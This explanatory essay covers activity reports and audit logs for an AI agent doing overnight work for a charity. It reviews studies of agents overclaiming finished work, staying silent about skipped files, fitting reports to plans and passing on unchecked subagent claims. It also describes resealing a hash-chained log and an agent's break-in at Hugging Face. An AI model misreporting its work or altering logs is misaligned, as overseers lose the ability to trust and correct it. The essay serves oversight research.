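A good reason often contains private information. The agent may have refused Peter because an old email suggests that he is Mrs Okafor's former husband and that she is afraid of him. If the agent copied that detail into the log, everyone who reviews its work would see it, perhaps including an outside IT contractor. The agent can instead record the reason code and a link to the email, which only people with mailbox access can open.

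The reply to Peter needs more care than the log. "I can't give you Mrs Okafor's address" confirms that the charity has it. A fraudster who learns that £900 is over the limit for refunds will ask for £499 next time. The agent can give outsiders a short, neutral answer and give the full reason only to its operator.

As with triggers, an agent may invent its reasons afterwards, and this is easy with a decline because nothing happened that could contradict the story. B argues that if no rule existed beforehand, nobody can tell a legitimate deadline from an excuse the responsible party wrote after learning the outcome. The same holds for a decline, so the log should cite, by number, a rule that predates the decision. When the agent relied on its own judgement, it should record the facts it used, such as "Newsletter in Sent folder, 15:40, 2,300 recipients", which the manager can check, rather than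 only a conclusion such as "sending it again seemed unhelpful".

If an agent turns away 40 junk invoices a night and lists each one, Peter's request will be buried among them. The report can group declines made under a rule and show only their number. Refusals on principle and declines for a new reason should get their own lines, because the manager might disagree with them or need to act.

### Keeping pending items from piling up

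The manager can answer pending items one at a time or by pattern. Answering each item is slower, but she knows what she is approving. In OpenJarvis, an "always yes" covers every later action with the same permission key, and the model assigns the keys. If the key for John's meeting covers only meetings with John, the risk is small, but if it covers all meetings, the agent can accept one from anyone who writes in. The request for approval should therefore state the pattern in plain words ("accept any meeting that John proposes during office hours"), and the permission should expire after a few months unless she renews it.

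Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the number of requests she should expect to find open:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of open requests, *λ* (lambda) is the average number that arrive per day, and *W* is the average number of days each one waits. If the agent makes 3 requests a day and the manager answers each after 2 days, an average of 3 × 2 = 6 requests are open. These are the requests from the past two days. The law holds even if requests arrive irregularly, provided that the manager answers them about as fast as they arrive over the long run.

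The length of the list also shows how long people wait. If the report usually lists 12 pending items and 3 arrive each day, people wait about 4 days for an answer, even if the manager believes she replies within 2. She can shorten the list by answering faster or by cutting the number of requests. At 3 requests a day and 2 days per answer, the list averages 6 items. A pattern approval that removes 1 request in 3 would reduce that to 4, provided she still takes 2 days over the rest.

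If she went ten days without answering, she would have 30 open requests, some about meetings that had already taken place. If every request instead expires after 6 days, no more than about 18 will be open on average, even if nobody ever replies.

B's advice on deadlines suggests choosing the date by a rule that someone set beforehand, such as a multiple of the time the work normally takes, so that others can judge whether it is reasonable. Three times the manager's usual 2 days gives the 6 days above. B also cites a measurement from a mailing list in which a deadline that was too short cut off roughly three-quarters of long-running work, so normal operation looked like repeated violations. Similarly, if requests expired after 24 hours, most of those sent to a manager who typically takes 2 days would expire before she reached them.

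When a request expires, the safe default is usually to do nothing, especially if the action is irreversible. But doing nothing can also cause harm, such as a missed grant deadline. For each pending item, the agent should record what it will do if it gets no answer, such as "If you haven't replied by Thursday at 17:00, I will ask the treasurer." If the operator approves a request late, the agent should check that the action still makes sense before carrying it out.

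The log should record an expired request as "no answer" rather than a refusal. Otherwise, an agent that learns from the manager's decisions, as OpenJarvis does, could conclude that she dislikes refunds when she was only on holiday. Lamm's template includes a similar instruction to keep several explanations in mind when a user goes quiet. His default of not repeating something when nothing has changed suits observations better than pending items. An unanswered refund request has to stay in the report every day, though one line is enough after the first time.

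B also proposes that software write a record as soon as an item enters a state, because an item that nobody resolves would otherwise leave no trace. If the log says "awaiting manager since Tuesday 02:40" and has no later entry for that item, the item is still waiting. B concedes that such a record can't show whether the agent is working on an "in progress" item or is stuck.

### How people respond when an AI hands work back

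In selective prediction, an AI system answers the cases it can judge reliably and defers the rest to a person. Bondi and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what the system should tell that person, using real data from wildlife conservation. They varied whether participants learned that the AI had deferred and whether participants saw its prediction. People judged the cases significantly more accurately when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

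This makes sense because a system that defers when it is unreliable will have poor guesses in those cases, and seeing a guess can bias people towards it. The charity therefore has a reason to leave out the agent's view when the agent is unsure, for example about whether two payments from the same donor are a mistake or two separate gifts.

Telling people about the handover made less difference in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 196 participants. People performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model passed them selected cases, whether or not they knew it had done so. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants' greater belief in their own ability. Together, the studies support handing over difficult cases, but they don't settle how much telling people contributes.

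*"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to deny a request. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful than the alternatives, and generally liked denials that steered them towards something else the chatbot could do. This suggests that when an agent refuses a task, its log entry should give a reason and a next step, such as "over the £500 limit, treasurer can approve". But the study measured how people perceived the denials, and people can like an explanation that isn't true.

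In all three studies, people were looking at the case or the request when the AI declined to handle it. The charity's manager sees a pending item hours later, among others. She also receives many items that the agent could judge perfectly well but has no authority to decide. Bondi and colleagues' reason for hiding the AI's view is much weaker for these items, since the agent may well be right that the £250 refund is due. A pending item should therefore show whether the agent lacks permission or confidence, and include a recommendation only if the agent lacks permission.

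## How accurate are agents' reports of their own work?

However well someone designs a report, the charity's manager can use it only if it is accurate. A self-report is any account of the work by the agent that did it, and it can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the charity changes its opening hours, and the agent spends part of a night updating the website:

- The agent leaves something out. It reports the new hours but doesn't mention that it also deleted an old events page.
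- It claims something it didn't do. It reports updating all five pages, but it opened only four.
- It claims more than its evidence shows. It updated all five pages and reports that visitors now see the right hours, but it never checked whether the site was still showing saved copies of the old pages.

The claim about five pages is an overclaim, a report of work or completion that the agent's own records contradict. The claim about visitors may turn out to be true, but the agent has no grounds for it yet. Leaving out the deleted page is not a false statement, but the deletion could be what the manager most needs to know.

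Four studies from 2026 measured these faults in agents that write code or review files. In all four, someone had asked for the work.

### What reports leave out

To find out how much of an agent's work its report covers, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. The agents took 355,942 actions in these sessions. For each session, the researchers compared the action log with the agent's final message, which served as its report. A language model split the message into separate claims, and either fixed rules or the model then matched each claim to at most one logged action. The omission rate is

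*Om* = 1 − *m* / *n*

where *n* is the number of actions in the log and *m* is the number that at least one claim matches.

The mean omission rate was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of this is because the reports were short compared with the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had 4 claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report of that length on a session of that length would have an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, or 93%, however honest it was. For example, the line about 19 replies to donors in the charity's specimen report would match only one action and have an omission rate of 95%, although it covers all 19.

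A high omission rate is therefore no sign that an agent is hiding something. The kind of action omitted matters more. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An omission rate for those alone would be more useful to an operator than the overall rate, in which reading a file counts as much as deleting one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken. These lists had a mean F1 score of 0.202 against the real logs, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score, because even a fully correct list scores low if it is much shorter than the log. A list of 4 correct actions, scored against a log of 59, gets 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14.

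The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. The manager therefore can't treat a brief report as a warning that the night's work went badly.

### Drifting back to the plan

Coding agents often state a plan before they start, and then depart from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the final report describes the plan or what actually happened. They reduced the steps in the report (*R*), the plan (*P*) and the log (*L*) to a few types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated what they call repair:

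*C*(*R*, *X*) = *LCS*(*R*, *X*) / |*R*|

*Rep* = *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*)

*LCS* is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. *C* is the share of reported steps that also appear, in the same order, in *X*, which is either the plan or the log.

For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it did all three planned steps. All three reported steps are in the plan, so *C*(*R*, *P*) = 1. Only two are in the log, so *C*(*R*, *L*) = 2/3, and repair is 1/3. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than it fits the work.

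Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence, the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in order:

*Div* = 1 − *LCS*(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

The correlation was 0.55. The researchers estimate that repair is 0.77 higher when an agent completely abandons its plan than when it completely follows it.

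Part of that rise comes from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so the report can't fit the plan better than the log does, and repair can't be above zero. The more of the plan the agent abandons, the higher repair can go. But the formulas don't require repair to be positive even then, and it usually was positive in the sessions with the most divergence.

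The finding matters because operators expect a report that matches the plan. If the charity's agent plans to update five pages and gives up after four, the manager is unlikely to question a report that lists five. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that their result doesn't show intent to mislead. An agent may simply base its summary on its plan.

### False and unsupported claims

The same researchers tried to measure the share of claims that the log didn't support, and got 35.3%. They draw no conclusion from this figure, because their method failed a check. Simple rules, such as looking for a file name in the log, could settle slightly less than half of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. The researchers then judged 99 of the claims the model had judged, without looking at its verdicts, and agreed with it on 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond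 chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.185.

The model marked 67% of the 99 claims as supported, while the hand check found support for only 36%. In one case the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Because the model's errors mostly favoured the agent, the researchers regard 35.3% as a lower bound. The 64% of claims that the hand check found unsupported doesn't represent reports in general, because the researchers picked the 99 claims to cover each of the model's verdicts and included none that the rules had settled.

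People did all the final checking in the other study of this collection. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and kept 435 after removing unsuitable reports. One researcher compared the claims with the conversation and tool records from before the report, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it claimed more than the records supported, but not just because a test was missing.

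Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check claims whose evidence was missing but kept reports with such claims in the total. The sample also includes only sessions that developers chose to publish, so it may leave out failed sessions that they abandoned.

To see what the errors look like, Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

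| Fault | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", though the page's add and edit controls still used the old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the list held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A definite cause for silent audio that no test had isolated |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the old version |

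The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one fault. They cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, which leaves out mistakes such as a wrong count that nobody checked, so the mix of errors across all reports may be different.

In one case from the set, an agent did real work but reported the result wrongly. A user asked it to resolve conflicts in a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done". The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried pushing to the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It then found that the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, but it had pushed to the main repository. It pushed the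 merged changes to the contributor's copy and checked that the pull request now pointed to them without conflicts.

The merge, the tests and the first push had all happened, so a reviewer who checked only those would have accepted the report. But "Done" was wrong, because the changes weren't where the user needed them. The charity's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it uploaded a correct and complete quarterly report to last year's grant page.

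Users took a median of three more messages to correct such errors. Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that automatically compares reports with records.

### Work the agent skipped

In real sessions, researchers often have to infer what a complete job would have been. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by setting the tasks themselves. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief, for example on whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompt asks the agent to state how it scoped the review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files.

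The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then sorted these incomplete runs by what the agent told the user.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
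|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Touched every file | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the silence misleading. Together they account for 622 of 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%. In one of the more extreme false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Silence can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave a better account of a partial review. It listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

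Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's omission rate counts actions that the agent took and didn't mention, while OverclaimBench counts files that the agent skipped and didn't mention. An operator usually has more reason to worry about skipped work. If the charity's agent reads 30 of 52 messages and reports on those 30, the manager needs to know about the other 22 far more than she needs a list of every folder it opened.

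Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed them at an even higher rate. Admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect, so the task explains at least part of that higher rate. Differences between tasks may also affect the 1.8 figure. A user who knows that an agent left 113 proofs unread can have someone read them, but would have no reason to if they believed the review was complete.

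The models failed in different ways. Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims in 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the unfinished work in 54. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the unfinished work in the other 25. An operator who switches models may therefore need to check reports for a different problem.

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues compared runs in which six of the models had to share the work with subagents (further agents that each take part of a job) with runs that forbade it. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers stress that subagents didn't make agents more honest about gaps. For an operator who just wants fewer misleading reports, the drop in incomplete reviews matters more, because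 misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 31%.

The charity can't use OverclaimBench to predict how often its own agent will overclaim. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. A language model judged the reports, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of the incomplete runs. Those consistent verdicts could still be wrong, but the count of skipped files doesn't depend on a judge.

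### Why the rates differ

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers far more sessions than the other studies, but counts only problems that made a developer object. A language model searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed almost half the episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

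Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent said that all ten parts were complete and working. In the next message, the developer reported an error that occurred because the database lacked a column the new feature needed.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
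| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that no claim refers to | Logged actions, averaged over 5,115 sessions | 90.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | All 1,140 runs | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims or silence about a gap | 774 incomplete runs | 80.4% |
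| Tang and colleagues | Episodes with inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes of pushback | 22.58% |

An agent's error rate depends heavily on whether we count claims or reports. If each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with four claims would have a 34% chance of containing at least one error. The 22.58% figure measures neither rate, because it is a share of complaints. If agents wrote better code but reported on it as accurately as before, developers would have fewer other complaints, and the share would rise.

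Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message. The larger share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports, though Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the problem is getting worse. The growth also wasn't statistically significant in either of the two settings, code editors and command-line tools, when each was considered separately.

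Sampling also matters. Yang and colleagues picked sessions at random, Smyth and colleagues wrote tasks that tempt an agent to skip files, and Tang and colleagues relied on what developers noticed and mentioned. The definitions differ too. Yang and colleagues count a wrong explanation of a technical fault as unfaithful, but that error falls outside OverclaimBench, which tests only what agents say about how much they read.

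Three of the rates are close to 36%: the 35.3% that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich set aside, the 37.24% of sampled reports and the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs. This is a coincidence, since the first is a share of claims, the second of reports and the third of test runs. The studies are also not fully independent, because all except OverclaimBench use overlapping material. Two use only SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues take more than a quarter of their sessions from it, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 disputed claims in episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled.

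Together, the studies suggest that false reports aren't just rare accidents. But they don't measure how likely any particular line in the charity's morning report is to be wrong.

### Does training reward the appearance of success?

During training, a person or program scores a model's attempts, and the model learns to do more of whatever scores well. It is easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether a report is honest. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may therefore favour correct code and messages that sound finished over honest reporting. They offer this as one possible explanation but don't test it.

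Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could teach a model to claim work it hasn't done. In the first, the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, so both earn the reward. An agent that admits a gap may even score lower than one that claims to have finished. In the second, the grader is accurate, but the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports. It never meets a case where it claims to have done the work without doing it, so it may learn to aim for the claim. Fixing the first problem requires showing graders the action log, while fixing the second requires harder tasks that models sometimes fail to finish.

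The most direct support comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on human feedback improved models' ability to convince evaluators more than it improved their correctness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. This fits the explanation, since harder tasks take more work to finish, but falsely reporting success takes no extra work.

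Yang and colleagues point to a similar effect in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to simulate the results of software tools. It began adding assurances of success to its simulated results, which raised its scores from a judge without making the results more accurate. But in another experiment they cite, a different judge chose a fixed persuasive answer that ignored the task over a GPT-4 model's answers in less than 1% of comparisons.

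None of this evidence shows that training caused the overclaims in the four studies. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final message and the other with a grader that also sees the log, and then compare the two copies' reports. Smyth and colleagues say that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work.

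OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, but the evidence that this works is mixed. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Every task in OverclaimBench was possible, so perhaps the training taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped partway through a long and tedious one.

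Some false reports may have a different cause. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. A charity's agent could similarly report that a standard gift form is complete because such forms usually are, without checking this one. Rewarding honesty might not help much here, because the agent may have no sign that it failed to check.

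### What the companies measure

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's tests and known risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

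If the charity's agent delegates website work to a subagent overnight, the manager reads one agent's summary of another agent's summary, and possibly neither agent has looked at the page. The report should mark that work as unverified until the main agent or ordinary software has checked it.

Both companies have released newer models since then. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic said the model behind its two releases matched or outperformed recent versions on most alignment measures. That statement is too general to show whether false completion claims have become rarer.

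The OverclaimBench rates come from older models and may not hold for an agent the charity sets up now. But a more capable model won't necessarily report more honestly. Smyth and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead users about an incomplete review.

### When nobody asked for the work

Tang and colleagues rely on users' objections for all their episodes, and Yang and colleagues rely on them for the 339 disputed claims. Tang and colleagues also instruct their model to ignore anything the agent decided to do on its own. These methods would detect no errors in the charity's overnight report, even if half of it were false, because nobody was awake to object.

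A user who is waiting for a result can also catch an error at once, but nobody is waiting when an agent works overnight. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it in isolation and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

Among the episodes in which Tang and colleagues could see a problem resolved, the agent corrected itself without pushback in only 2.99%. This figure covers all kinds of problem and probably understates self-correction, because the data omit mistakes that an agent fixes before the developer notices. How often an unprompted agent corrects its own report remains unknown.

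Methods that don't depend on a complaint are more useful for unprompted work. The charity could calculate the omission rate for any night from just a log and a report. Comparing claims with records, as Yang and colleagues did for their 435 reports, also works without a user. This comparison is harder when the claim is about completeness and the agent had only a broad standing instruction, such as to flag anything urgent.

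The method behind OverclaimBench works wherever ordinary software has a full list of what the agent should have read. For example, a mail system's records could show whether an agent that reports having "gone through the inbox" opened every message.

It isn't clear whether reports on unprompted work are more or less accurate than those in the studies. Thanking a donor is simpler than reviewing 519 files, and agents in OverclaimBench had fewer opportunities to overclaim on simple tasks. On the other hand, a developer who objects during a session often gets the report corrected before anyone else relies on it, whereas an overnight error can go uncorrected for hours, and the next run may treat it as fact. If tonight's activity report wrongly lists the Hartwell Trust's quarterly report as delivered, tomorrow's agent won't send it.

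## What can a separate log prove about an agent's work?

The charity's manager could catch a false line about the Hartwell Trust by checking the mail server's record of the rejected message. That record is good evidence because the agent didn't write it, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make the same point about the action log. If the agent's report mistakenly lists a letter as sent, the log will contain no call to the mail tool.

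The log includes some of the agent's own words, such as the text of an email. It proves that the agent submitted those words, but not that they are true.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for activity logs, which they wanted investigators to use to trace harm to its source after an incident. They didn't base their argument on agents misreporting their work. They suggested that both the company running an agent and the providers of its tools could keep logs. The company's log is better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, and the provider's log may reveal more about what the tool did. In the Hartwell case, the agent software's log shows the call to the mail tool, but only the mail system's records show the rejection.

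### What the log has to record

An audit trail is a chronological record, protected against alteration, that a third party can use to reconstruct what happened and under whose authority.

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, its model version and any agent that gave it the task | Website subagent, started by the overnight agent |
| What did it do? | The tool, its settings and the result | Edited the contact page, no error |
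| When? | Start and end, from a clock the agent can't set | 02:31:07 to 02:31:09 |
| On which input? | The exact message or file version | Volunteer's email of 18:20, page version 41 |
| Under whose authority? | The rule or approval, and who gave it | Instruction 3, from the manager |

Who authorised an action is hard to establish when one agent passes work to another. *behalf* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) describes a logging package that records the whole chain from a person through the agent and subagent to the tool. If nobody can establish who authorised the action, the package records that instead of accepting whatever name the calling program gave.

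The software should write one entry before each call and another after it, so that a crash halfway through still leaves a trace. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this for the coding agent Codex and also records permission requests. It uses hooks, which are points where the agent's software notifies another program of an event. Because hooks can miss some tools, the system also saves the full transcript, and it records a gap if it doesn't recognise a line.

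The exact version of the input matters because files change. If the entry contains only "donor list", nobody can tell next month which version the agent read. The software can solve this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's content. Any change to the file would give a different hash.

### A chain of five entries

A log is itself a file, so someone with access can edit it. A hash chain makes this harder to hide, because each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and on the hash before it:

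*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is the record in entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h*(*i*) is the entry's hash. Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, logs agents' actions this way. According to its PyPI page, it uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and puts 64 zeros where the first entry would otherwise need a previous hash.

SHA-256 is too laborious to do by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 0. The charity's agent has sent five mailings, and each record is the number of people one mailing went to.

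| Entry | Recipients | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 × 12 + 5 = 89 | 089 |
| 3 | 400 | 7 × 89 + 400 = 1,023 | 023 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 × 23 + 8 = 169 | 169 |
| 5 | 20 | 7 × 169 + 20 = 1,203 | 203 |

The third mailing went to 400 people instead of 40, and someone changes the number in entry 3 to 40 to hide the error. Recalculating the hash of entry 3 now gives 663, but the log contains 023. If the forger replaces that hash too, the hash of entry 4 comes out as 649 instead of the recorded 169. The hashes won't all match again until the forger has replaced every later one.

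The forger can recalculate the hashes, because the function is public and needs no password. This is called resealing. With 40 in entry 3, the resealed chain ends in 663, 649 and 563, and every link is correct. The forger can also delete entry 3 and reseal the remaining records 12, 5, 8 and 20, whose hashes 012, 089, 631 and 437 form a valid chain. Deleting the newest entry requires no resealing, since the first four entries are already a valid chain.

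A chain of records that a company holds itself exposes accidental damage and careless edits, but anyone who can rewrite the whole file can reseal it after an edit as easily as after a deletion. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* therefore claims too much when it describes such a chain as proof that nobody altered or reordered the records, and warns only that some may be missing.

### An outside witness

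Halo-record's remedy is a witness, a party outside the log-keeper's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness stored "5 entries, 203" at 06:00, the edited log would not match because it ends in 563, and the log with the deletion would not match because it has four entries. The comparison still works as the log grows, since the fifth entry's hash must remain 203.

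After deleting an entry, a forger could try to restore the count by adding an invented one. This is easy with the toy function, because a false mailing to 144 people gives 7 × 437 + 144 = 3,203, and the log again has five entries and ends in 203. Real logs use SHA-256 because no one knows a practical way to find such a match for it.

The person checking the log has to trust the witness. If a supplier runs the charity's agent, the manager can be the witness herself. The software could text her the two numbers each morning. It shouldn't email them, because the agent manages her inbox. But if she later has to convince a funder, she will need a witness the funder trusts. Kuan intends to pay for the project by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

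A witness doesn't protect entries written since it last stored the numbers. If it does this once a day, someone has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. It also can't show that the software failed to write an entry. The witness proves only that entries it has already covered are still there and unchanged, although PyPI presents it as the way to prove completeness.

Where the logging program runs therefore matters too. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. The program can be part of the agent's own application, run as a separate process whose signing key the agent can't reach, or run on hardware that can prove which software it is running. If the logger is part of the application, an agent that can run any command on its machine may be able to alter the logger or switch it off. For a small office, a separate process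 with its own storage is a reasonable minimum.

### What an intact log leaves open

Even if the witness's numbers match and the log is complete, the manager knows only which calls the agent made, not whether they worked. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The agent did make the edit, but the search page still requested 100 results each time, so nothing changed for the user. The results of calls can also mislead. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tools that return an empty, shortened or out-of-date result, which the agent mistakes for a success.

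A call can succeed even when the agent should not have made it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of a refund for a charge called C2. Before making the refund, the agent needs evidence that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent looks up a different charge, C1, and finds matching values, it still has no evidence about C2. The refund may follow the rules and go through, and C2 may even be a duplicate, but the agent had no grounds for acting. A reviewer can find this error in a log that identifies the input to each call. To learn whether anyone allowed the refund, she also needs a record of the permission decision, which an ordinary action log may lack.

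A single logged call can contain many actions. An agent that can run scripts may send 400 emails with one command, and the log may contain only the script's name. Agents use such general-purpose tools heavily. In *EPISTEME* (2026), a study in which coding agents declared a purpose for each tool call, two models made 3,714 command-line calls over 400 completed runs and declared 96.3% of them read-only. Because the agents supplied these labels themselves, that percentage is closer to a self-report than to an independent log. If the charity gives its agent a command line, the log should also record what each command changed.

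The agent's reasons are the hardest thing to establish. Sato proposes that an agent declare its goal, reasoning and confidence before each action, and that the software store the declaration before carrying out the action. The software then compares the action with the declaration and alerts a person if they don't match. This prevents the agent from inventing a reason after learning the result, but the declared reason may not be the real one. *From Evidence to Action* notes that a record of what information was available doesn't show what the model relied on either.

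### Comparing the state before and after

A direct way to find out what an agent changed is to compare the mailbox, website or bank account before and after its run. The charity's software could take one snapshot at 18:00 and another at 06:00, and store both where the agent can't alter them. The changes should match the log:

state before + logged changes = state after

For example, the log might list 20 sent emails when the Sent folder has grown by 21. The agent may have sent the unlogged email through a script, or a volunteer working late may have sent it. Matching the messages one by one is safer than comparing totals, because the totals would still match if the agent sent one unlogged email and deleted another from the folder.

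Snapshots also reveal changes that nobody thought to check for. If the agent deleted an old events page while updating the opening hours, the page will be missing from the second snapshot, whether or not the deletion is recorded in the report or the log. The method suits overnight work especially well because few people are making changes then. During a working day, the software would have to separate the agent's edits from everyone else's.

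Snapshots miss actions that don't change the data they record. If the agent read Mrs Okafor's address and passed it to Peter through an unlogged web form, the donor list would look the same in the morning. The charity can catch this only by controlling and logging the ways data can leave its systems. The second snapshot should also capture what matters to the people affected. For a website correction, this means loading the page as a visitor would.

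### Linking claims to evidence

A complete log can be too long to read, and the manager may not know that it is complete. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had to reconstruct an AI agent's actions after the agent broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using language models to analyse "the full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. A later account from the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". Reading them at one a minute would take about twelve days without a break, and the recovered records don't show how many others are missing.

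If the claims in a report link to entries in the log, the manager can check them without reading the whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an action to the call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the call that verified it. In their data, one agent claimed to have posted a review comment, and its log contained a single call that did so. Another claimed to have created a pull request, but its log contained only calls that read existing material. If the interface had required links, there would have been no matching call to link to the second claim.

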